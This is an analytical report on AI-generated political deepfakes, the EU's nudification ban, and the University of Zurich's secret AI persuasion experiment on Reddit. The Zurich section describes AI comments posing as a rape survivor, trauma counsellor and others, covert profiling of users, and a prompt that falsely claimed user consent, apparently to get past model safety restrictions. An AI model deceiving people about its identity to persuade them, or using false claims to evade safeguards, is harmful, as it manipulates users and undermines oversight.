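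Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the Act will lead platforms to delete lawful material. The Act protects a service that removes an image in good faith, even if the request was baseless, and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. California's AB 2655 had the same imbalance. The objection carries less weight for intimate images than for political video, because mistakenly removing an intimate image rarely deprives voters of information.

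### The European ban on nudification apps

In May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described as global outrage over Grok. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and otherwise mostly relaxed or delayed its rules. Public anger had not stopped the company in January, but it helped to raise L for the whole industry by the end of the year.

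The EU AI Act has two new prohibitions, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. One covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit conduct, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it is illegal to sell a system that is built to make such material or lacks reasonable safety measures against it, or to use any system to make it.

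The rule on safety measures is the one that matters for Grok, because xAI can truthfully describe it as a general chatbot. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says safeguards must reliably prevent such images, account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report. After January 2026, xAI could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards a provider might use. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

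The ban's wording leaves a gap for the kind of image that started the scandal. A bikini covers the intimate parts, so a picture that adds one to a clothed woman may be legal even if she objects. Transparent clothing is a less clear case. Guidelines from the Commission may settle some of these questions. It is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

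Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading through their services. These companies have more to lose than an anonymous website does. One day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). A day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators may have no office, staff or money in Europe, and a fine of 7 per cent of turnover will not deter a company that regulators cannot find. Regulators can easily find xAI, so the unfinished case under the older Act is a better test of whether Europe will enforce the new one.

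## Election deepfakes in Hungary, Argentina and the Netherlands

Most of the political cases so far come from the United States, where two parties compete, candidates need no coalition partners and courts strongly protect political speech. In 2025 and 2026, politicians or their supporters in Hungary, Argentina and the Netherlands also drew criticism for AI-made attacks. Viktor Orbán's party defended its videos, Javier Milei mocked a former president impersonated in a deepfake, and Geert Wilders apologised.

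### Hungary: videos of a future that had not happened

Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010 and faced an election on 12 April 2026. His main opponent was Péter Magyar, whose centre-right party, Tisza, led most opinion polls. In *Fidesz and AI* (2025), the Hungarian news site Telex reported in August that a group spreading propaganda for Orbán's party, Fidesz, had bought tens of millions of views on Facebook for its AI-made videos. One video, which few viewers could have taken for news, showed Magyar sailing down the river Tisza in a plastic bathtub with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

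By October the videos were closer to real events. Magyar had taken a life-sized cardboard cutout of Orbán on stage at some of his rallies. Balázs Németh, a Fidesz politician who had opposed the use of AI that summer, showed a video on his programme that began with real footage of one such rally and continued with AI-generated scenes. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reports that he told viewers beforehand, with a smile, that AI had made it. Anyone who saw only a copy of the clip would have missed that introduction.

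On 28 October Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's chief political aide (the two are not related), posted a 38-second video on Facebook in which Magyar seemed to say that he would cut pensions. The video carried no label, according to *Incident 1420* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Magyar called the video a deepfake and announced a criminal complaint the next day. The aide accused him of trying to silence the truth, according to Reuters' *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* (2025).

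Since 2013, it has been a crime in Hungary to make or publish a false recording in order to damage someone's honour, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Orbán's government introduced the law after a news site published a staged video of vote-buying at a by-election. Magyar filed his complaint, but no charge is known to have followed before the election.

In early February 2026, Viktor Orbán himself posted a deepfake video in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gives Magyar orders in Hungarian and Magyar replies that he must win the election first. OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026), a machine-written entry in a log of AI incidents, reports more than 1.5 million views in a country of about 9.5 million people, although one person can account for several views. Orbán wrote openly that "for now, this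 is only the work of artificial intelligence," adding that a bad decision on 12 April could make it real (Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*).

That same month the party's Budapest branch published a video of a little girl waiting for her father, who is then shown kneeling in mud and being shot at close range. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán’s Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video* reports that the video ended by warning that such things could happen if people did not vote for Fidesz. Magyar called it "soulless manipulation". Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, did not deny the use of AI, according to an agency report carried by WDEZ. He said that the war in Ukraine killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people every day, and that "what we see is the reality of the war".

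The Fidesz defences vary in strength. The execution video attributes nothing to a real person and frightens even viewers who know the scene is not real, so it is closer to a brutal campaign poster than to a forgery. Critics can fairly object that Magyar had no plan to send Hungarians to war, but a poster could make the same false claim. The von der Leyen video attributes invented words to Magyar, although viewers who read Orbán's caption knew that the scene was invented. The defence of the pensions video is the weakest, because the video was useful mainly to the extent that viewers believed Magyar had made the promise, and nothing on it indicated that he had not.

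The European Commission criticised Orbán's video as misleading and urged him to respect fair political communication. This was unlikely to embarrass Fidesz, which was campaigning against the Commission and had just shown the Commission's president giving orders to Hungarians. A site close to an opposition party, the Democratic Coalition, had also used AI-made videos to campaign against voting rights for Hungarian citizens abroad (EDMO's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment*).

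Tisza won the election on 12 April and ended Orbán's sixteen years in power. It had led most polls before the pensions video appeared, so the result, like Paxton's defeat in Texas, does not show what effect the videos had.

### How European advertising rules changed the videos' reach

The European Union's political advertising law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, took full effect on 10 October 2025. Advertisements must be labelled as political, with the name of whoever paid for them and the election they concern, and a notice must give the sums spent. Campaigns may use personal data to target online advertisements only with people's explicit consent, and may not build profiles from data such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run political advertisements in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual turnover.

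The regulation does not require advertisements to be true, so a correctly labelled and financed deepfake of Magyar would have complied with it. The EU's AI Act separately requires disclosure of deepfakes, but that duty did not yet apply to any of these campaigns.

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the rules took full effect, saying the rules created operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Votta's *Political Ad Spend Tracker* describes how attention in the Dutch market then shifted back to traditional media, which must now publish more about who pays for political advertisements.

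Meta's ban on political advertisements mattered more in Hungary than in the Netherlands. Telex had been unable to find out where the propaganda group got the hundreds of millions of forints that its Facebook campaign must have cost. The regulation would have required the source to be disclosed, but by the time it applied, Facebook no longer accepted the advertisements. Fidesz politicians could still post on their own pages for free, as Orbán did with the von der Leyen video, and Alliance4Europe's audit of the election found that some paid campaigning continued despite the ban. The ban therefore made mass distribution harder to buy, which favours politicians who already have a large following.

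### Argentina: a false withdrawal on the eve of the vote

The city of Buenos Aires elected half of its legislature on Sunday 18 May 2025. President Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, was competing for right-wing votes with PRO, former president Mauricio Macri's party, which had governed the city since 2007. The night before the vote, a video spread on X in which an AI-generated Macri said he was withdrawing PRO's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, to stop the left-wing Kirchnerist movement from winning. The fake Macri told people to vote for Manuel Adorni, Milei's candidate. The AI Incident Database and the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* both report a second video, in which a fake Lospennato announced her own withdrawal.

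Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) describes a low-quality clip that seemed to come from Milei's supporters online. Macri blamed people in the "closest circle" of Milei's party, but nobody has established who made the clip. The electoral court confirmed that nine X accounts had posted it, including that of Gordo Dan ("Fat Dan"), a well-known pro-Milei commentator. The court's order gives no view counts.

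When Milei voted on Sunday, reporters asked him about PRO's complaint. He called Macri a crybaby who was "muy de cristal", or very fragile, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Milei tras la denuncia de fake news*. In the following days he defended the people behind the video on grounds of free expression, according to Ground News' *Milei Defends the Broadcast of a Fake Video that Harms Macri*. An opinion article, Buenos Aires Times' *From ‘Caputito’ to ‘Fat Dan’* (2025), accused him of claiming free expression for his allies while encouraging hatred of journalists.

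Free expression is a serious objection to courts deleting political posts hours before a vote, because a judge in a hurry can delete a true post and nobody can appeal in time. But it is a poor defence of this video, because whether a candidate is still standing is a matter of fact, and a false answer can lead people to waste their vote. Even Judge Mendez, who struck down California's deepfake law, thought a state could ban false statements about how to vote, and a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn comes close to that.

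### What the court could do before the polls opened

PRO's lawyers complained to the city's electoral court at 22:57 on Saturday, and three judges signed an order less than four hours later, between 02:43 and 02:49 on Sunday (Tribunal Electoral's *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025)). They could rule so quickly because the question was simple. The court's own records showed that Lospennato had not withdrawn, and Macri had denied the video on his verified account. A court asked to rule overnight on the Hungarian pensions video would have had no such record of what Magyar intended.

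The order gave X two hours to delete the posts from when it received notice. The court left PRO's lawyers to write and deliver that notice. If they had done so at once, the deadline would have fallen just before 5 a.m., about three hours before voting began. Any delay in reaching someone at X early on a Sunday would have left less time before the polls opened. Euronews (2025) asked X for comment and reported no reply. It is unclear when X removed the posts or whether it removed them all.

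Even immediate compliance would have left copies in private messages and on other accounts. The court also published its decision on its website and told the body that runs the city's elections to publicize it. This publicity may have been more useful to confused voters, since an official notice that Lospennato was still a candidate corrects the lie wherever they heard it.

PRO had also asked the court to obtain the account holders' details from the platforms and to order Milei's party not to endorse the video or benefit from it. The judges granted neither request and sent the file to prosecutors. Under Argentina's electoral code, using deception to make someone vote a certain way carries a sentence of two months to two years in prison, but no conviction over the video is publicly known. Only X had to do anything that night. In the decision rule, L stayed close to zero for the people who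 had posted the video, even though the judges worked quickly.

Adorni came first with about 30 per cent of the vote, ahead of Leandro Santoro, a candidate of the Peronist opposition, with about 27 per cent. Lospennato came third with 15.9 per cent. For the video to have put Adorni ahead of Santoro, it would have had to move about 2.8 per cent of all voters from Lospennato to Adorni. That is roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have chosen her:

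2.8 ÷ (15.9 + 2.8) ≈ 0.15

One crude clip is unlikely to have had an effect that large overnight. But the city allocates seats proportionally, so a much smaller shift could have cost PRO a seat.

More deepfakes followed in the elections later that year. In September, fake videos showed Milei and Axel Kicillof, the opposition governor of Buenos Aires province, speaking against their own governments, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Political Disinformation in Argentina* (2025). In October, others showed Macri and the Peronist candidate Jorge Taiana, and courts opened inquiries (OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025)). Neither entry identifies who made the videos, and the targets came from several parties, so the later videos cannot be attributed to Milei's side alone. A bill published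 by the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Argentina's Congress, cites the Macri video as a reason to ban AI impersonation meant to deceive voters. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### The Netherlands: an apology without a penalty

On 27 October 2025, two days before the Dutch general election, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, members of parliament for Geert Wilders's anti-immigration Party for Freedom (PVV), secretly ran a Facebook page called "We are NOT filing charges against Geert Wilders". The page had published an AI-made image of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, in handcuffs between two policemen. More than 800 people liked the image, and the comments included at least ten death threats. The page drew 500,000 visitors a day, according to Dutch News' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs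 over Timmermans AI threats* (2025).

This was concealed at first. In December 2024, the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer linked Boon to at least six such pages, and five of them soon went offline, according to the biographical article *Maikel Boon*. When another member asked him about this in parliament that month, he denied any involvement and said he would never contribute to such a page. The remaining page stayed up for another ten months and disappeared only after de Volkskrant approached the two men.

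Wilders, who had himself used material from the page on X, called the images "inappropriate and outrageous" and apologised to Timmermans. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that Timmermans demanded the removal of Boon and Crijns and accused Wilders in a debate that evening of running a "hate factory". Wilders took no action against either MP. The ballot was already final, so he could not have struck off their names, but he could have refused to let them sit with his party in parliament.

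GroenLinks-PvdA reported the images and the threats to the police, and the police team that protects politicians opened an inquiry. Slander in Dutch law means damaging someone's reputation with a knowingly false accusation, and it carries up to two years in prison. Bart Schermer, a privacy expert, argued in Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) that the images met that standard. No court has ruled on his argument, and neither man is publicly known to have been charged.

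Parliament's own inquiry got no further. Its integrity board received sixteen complaints and dropped the part about Crijns, who had not returned after the election. Boon spoke to the board twice but answered none of its questions about the images. He wanted the complainants' names to check that they existed, if necessary by driving past their homes or ringing the bell, which the board called inappropriate. In April 2026 he stopped cooperating. The report of the College van onderzoek integriteit (2026) explains that the board cannot search for evidence and relies on published sources and what the member tells it. By September the inquiry had stalled, according to Drimble's *PVV´er Boon wilde collega-Kamerleden thuis opzoeken na klachten AI-beelden* (2026). In the opinion piece *Kindermoraliteit in de Kamer*, van der Vorst complained that staying silent had worked.

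The PVV continued to use AI heavily after the apology. Researchers who monitored 30 Dutch municipalities before the local elections of March 2026 found 192 posts with AI-made visuals in ten days. The PVV was again the biggest producer, and 90 per cent of all parties' AI content had no label, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026). The count includes harmless graphics as well as realistic fakes, so it does not show that the party repeated what Wilders had apologised for.

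Leefbaar Rotterdam, a local Dutch party, was stricter about a milder offence. It excluded the politician Patricia Reichman after she used AI to make herself look much younger in her campaign photograph (OECD's *Dutch Politician Excluded After AI-Retouched Campaign Photo Causes Controversy* (2026)). Unlike Boon's picture, which attacked an opponent whom PVV voters disliked, hers deceived her own party's voters.

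### Possible reasons for the different answers

| | Hungary | Argentina | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the material | The prime minister, his aide and a party branch | Supporters' accounts | Two members of parliament, in secret |
| Leader's answer | Defence | Mockery, then free speech | Apology |
| Did the leader need other parties? | No | Yes, in Congress | Yes |
| Influence over the bodies handling complaints | Strong | Little | Little |
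| Legal steps before the vote | Criminal complaint | Removal order in under four hours | Police inquiry |

The need for coalition partners seems to explain Wilders's apology. No Dutch party comes near a majority alone, while Fidesz governed without depending on any rival. But Milei's party held a small minority in Congress and needed PRO's votes, and he still insulted PRO's founder, Macri, on polling day. He added that their relationship was not broken, and in October the two parties ran together in the city. PRO had just come third in its own stronghold, so it probably needed Milei more than he needed it. Wilders also had few partners left to win over, having brought down the governing coalition in June 2025. OPB's *Wilders throws Dutch politics into turmoil* (2025) quotes Rob Jetten, who later became prime minister, saying that working with him in a coalition "won't go well".

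Control of institutions is a plausible explanation in Hungary, where a parliament dominated by Fidesz had elected the chief prosecutor. An aide who expects no charge has little reason to back down. But Dutch police and prosecutors, whom Wilders did not control, also brought no charge before the vote. In Argentina, Milei did not control the court that ruled against his supporters, and he was no more polite after the ruling.

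Politicians did not apologise more readily where courts acted faster. The Argentine judges were the quickest, yet the politician who faced their order was the least apologetic. Dutch courts are slow with such cases, so Wilders cannot have apologised out of fear of a quick verdict. Pepijn van Houwelingen, an MP for another far-right party, posted a doctored picture of two ministers with a Nazi flag in September 2022. An appeal court upheld his conviction in April 2026 and fined him €450 (Dutch News' *Forum voor Democratie MP loses appeal over Nazi flag tweet* (2026)). Prosecutors dropped a separate case over one of Wilders's own campaign posts in May 2026, more than six months after the election (NL Times' *Prosecutors drop case against Wilders* (2026)).

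Two other differences may matter more. Wilders could condemn something that other people had done in secret, whereas Orbán would have had to disown his own post. Milei could also have condemned other people's actions, but he did not. The Dutch images had drawn death threats, and Wilders himself has lived under guard for more than twenty years because of threats. Defending the page would have been especially awkward for him two days before a close election.

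Three cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, and the three countries cover at most three, so almost any explanation can be made to fit by adding a condition. The leaders' motives are also guesses, because none of them explained why he answered as he did. Like the American cases, these three leave out any fake that a party quietly withdrew.

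Comparing Wilders's conduct in 2017 and 2025 removes some of the differences between countries. In February 2017 he posted a cheapfake that put a rival, Alexander Pechtold, in a crowd under a banner demanding sharia for the Netherlands. Pechtold said that it had brought him a torrent of abuse and asked politicians to stop posting fake pictures of one another (Dutch News (2017)). Wilders does not appear to have apologised. The courts and the need for coalition partners were much the same in both years, so they are unlikely to explain why he apologised in 2025. One difference is that he had posted the 2017 image himself.

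## The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes awards a "delta" to the commenter responsible. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used the forum to measure how persuasive AI is. The team posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, without telling the forum's members or moderators. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

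The researchers defended the experiment for more than a month after disclosing it to the moderators in March 2025. Then, within a few days, they dropped their plans to publish the results and apologised.

### How the experiment worked

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which won 137 deltas. Alpert and Adams (2025) write in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the team disclosed 34 accounts, of which Reddit had removed 21 and 13 were still active.

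The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each new post at random to one of three versions of the software. The generic version saw only the post. For the personalised version, another AI model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The team trained the third version on comments that had won deltas, so it imitated the forum's style. Each version drafted 16 replies, a further model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the team's account posted it after at least ten minutes.

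| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, forum style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised version did better than 99 per cent of individual users. But the team had commented on 1,061 posts and kept only the 478 that were not later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI results are based on roughly 70 successful comments. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

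The figures also can't show how much of the success came from good arguments and how much from lies about who was making them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment written as a man who had been raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another attacked Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third was written as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Other comments were written as a trauma counsellor, a surrogate mother, a doctor, a lawyer and a veteran. The invented identities probably helped, because readers are reluctant to challenge someone who says he was raped.

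The researchers wrote in the draft that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. However, Logan MacGregor, a user who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one account as a bot and suspected a foreign government was behind it, but had not reported it.

### The researchers' defence

In the draft, written while the experiment was still running, the team promised to tell the community when it ended. Steve Kramer, by contrast, kept quiet until the magician exposed him. On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators. They admitted breaking the rule on AI comments and apologised for that, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

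The researchers' case for secrecy was reasonable. Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly used paid volunteers who knew researchers were watching them, and people on their guard may be harder to persuade. Anyone planning to manipulate an election would not announce it. The researchers told Engadget that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks (Bhaskar, 2025, *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment*).

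They also said that a team member had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that none advocated a harmful position. However, The Decoder describes a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the reviewer missed it or the team had a narrow idea of harm. This kind of review also could not protect anyone from the false identities, since the reviewers had to approve them.

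The researchers' weakest claim was that they had ethics approval. A university committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the platform's rules. The moderators said that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

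The team's prompt instructing its software to guess users' characteristics also falsely said that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. Alpert and Adams interpret this claim as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

### What the moderators and ethicists objected to

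The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April in *META*, a post signed by the CMV Mod Team (2025). They said they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. This answers only part of the researchers' argument, because a test on old discussions cannot show whether a live user would change their mind. Whether or not that method would have been enough, the moderators' main objection was that they wanted a forum where people could assume they were talking to other people.

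Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University made a similar point in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asking whether the forum could still function if members suspected one another of being bots. The researchers had mainly considered whether a comment might upset its reader. MacGregor thought they had hardly considered the community until its members complained.

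Researchers who study online communities severely criticised the experiment. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) takes its title from a remark by Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Others compared the study unfavourably with Facebook's 2012 experiment, in which the company altered users' news feeds to see whether their moods changed. Giovanni Spitale, who studies AI persuasion at the University of Zurich, also opposed experimenting on Reddit's users without their knowledge.

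Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, gave a more measured answer in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst accepts that researchers may sometimes go without consent, provided that:

- the risk is no greater than in daily life
- no other method can answer the question
- the knowledge is worth it
- the researchers tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data

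Anyone studying a community also needs the agreement of whoever looks after it, as a researcher in a school needs the head teacher's. By this standard, a secret experiment on AI persuasion could be ethical in some communities, but not on a forum whose moderators would have refused. Hurst thought that using an AI account posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, but admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

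### From a private complaint to an apology

The moderators spent about a week agreeing on a complaint that asked the university to apologise, review how the study had won approval and advise against publication. MacGregor said the researchers answered questions quickly and handed over their ethics documents, but would not give up publication or make the apology the moderators wanted. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said that it had no power to stop publication, and that doing so would be out of proportion to the value of the findings, since the risks were "minimal".

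After more than a month of this, the moderators went public on Saturday 26 April. Press coverage followed, and on Monday evening Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands". On Tuesday the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

A few days later, the researchers offered the community a fuller apology, which they called "full and deeply felt", and said that they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They still said they had carried out the study in good faith, and their regret was for the distress it had caused. MacGregor thought a press office had edited the text but believed the regret was genuine. The researchers gave up their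 paper with this apology, whereas Wilders's two MPs faced no consequences when he apologized to Timmermans.

### Criticism, the legal threat or the employer?

Private criticism and the formal warning the university issued before 26 April did not dissuade the researchers from publishing. Whatever changed their minds probably happened between that Saturday and the following Tuesday, when the public outcry and Reddit's threat came almost together.

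The legal threat came about a day before the announcement that the paper would be dropped, so it is a plausible cause. But Lee never said publicly what Reddit would demand, and no lawsuit is known to have followed. Dropping the paper would also not have undone the breach of Reddit's user agreement. The threat gave the team more reason to stop using the data, which it did, although the moderators may have raised that too.

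Publicity better explains the decision on the paper. One researcher told Spitale that the team was receiving dozens of death threats and begged him to keep the name secret to protect the researcher's family. The moderators and the university were already withholding the researchers' names. Journal articles normally name their authors, so any researcher who wanted to stay anonymous had to give up publishing, whether or not the critics had persuaded them. Ethical argument therefore does not deserve credit for the whole result.

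The university's influence is the hardest to judge. It insisted that the researchers had acted "on their own accord". *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later told Swissinfo the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that no Zurich researcher or student was working on the project while it ran. If so, the university could not have threatened the lead researcher's job. It is unclear how this account fits with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator, or with the draft's claim that the university's committee had approved the study. The university may still have pressed the team privately once reporters started calling.

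Reddit's bans had little effect on the study, because the team finished collecting its data with the remaining accounts. A Reddit spokesperson said that the company had caught most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, which is consistent with the figures from Alpert and Adams (21 of 34, or about 62 per cent).

According to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand, and Reddit said it was doing more to check that users are human. The university opened an investigation but does not appear to have published its findings. The researchers also promised to follow stricter safeguards, but outsiders cannot check whether they have because they don't know who the researchers are.

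### Amnesty's pictures of Colombian protests

Amnesty International gave in to criticism without any known legal threat. In spring 2023, its Norwegian branch posted AI-generated images on Twitter to mark the second anniversary of mass protests in Colombia, during which police had killed and injured demonstrators. The best-known image showed police dragging away a woman draped in the Colombian flag. A note on the images disclosed that they were made with AI.

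Photojournalists objected that real pictures existed, some taken at great risk, and that invented ones would make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Viewers also noticed mistakes, such as the flag's colours in the wrong order. Amnesty said it had wanted to protect protesters from state reprisals. This was a serious reason, since police can identify people from photographs, but blurring the faces in real photographs would have addressed much of the concern.

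Amnesty removed the pictures within days. Its director for the Americas, Erika Guevara Rosas, told the Guardian that the organisation took the criticism seriously and did not want the argument to distract from the victims. Like the Zurich researchers, Amnesty did not quite say it had been wrong.

Amnesty could retreat by deleting a few posts and using photographs instead, while the researchers gave up four months of work. Amnesty's pictures were also labelled and mostly did not deceive people, so they were a much milder offence than the comments on Reddit, yet the organisation withdrew them faster.

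### Whose approval each of them needed

Amnesty's influence depends on people believing its reports. Governments it accuses of abuses have a strong incentive to call its evidence fabricated, and an invented picture of police violence makes that easier. The photojournalists were also natural allies, since human rights groups rely on their pictures, and Terman found that criticism from friends is the most effective kind. In the decision rule, R was large for Amnesty and G was only the attention that a few posts could bring.

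For the Zurich team, criticism threatened G itself, because researchers gain from a study when a journal publishes it and colleagues cite it. The team had lost the approval of the people who would judge the work's value. The moderators asked that the study not be published because, they wrote, researchers "should have a disincentive" to experiment on communities in this way. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) urged journal editors, peer reviewers and ethics boards to be especially vigilant about such studies.

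Journals can also act after publication. In June 2024, *Current Psychology* published another paper, which analysed posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia. Members of the forum complained that nobody had asked for their consent, and the journal later retracted the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports. The researchers had only collected public posts and had deceived nobody.

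Withholding publication denies researchers credit more reliably than it keeps their findings from the public. The Zurich team took its draft offline, but Retraction Watch kept a copy and news organisations had already reported the success rates. Those figures are therefore public without having gone through peer review, which might have corrected them.

A campaign that posts a deepfake wants attention and needs no editor's permission to publish. Campaign consultants can also work without the approval of the American Association of Political Consultants. Employers can't be relied on to discipline staff over a video they ordered themselves. Ted Cruz could dismiss Rick Tyler for a falsehood that embarrassed him, but Joanna Rodriguez was defending the Schumer video on behalf of the committee that employed her.

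Companies can escape these sanctions as easily as campaigns can. The Coalition thinks many more harmful experiments with generative AI are probably under way in industry, with even less oversight than scientists have. A company testing persuasion for its own products would not need to publish in a journal and would have little reason to tell the moderators afterward.
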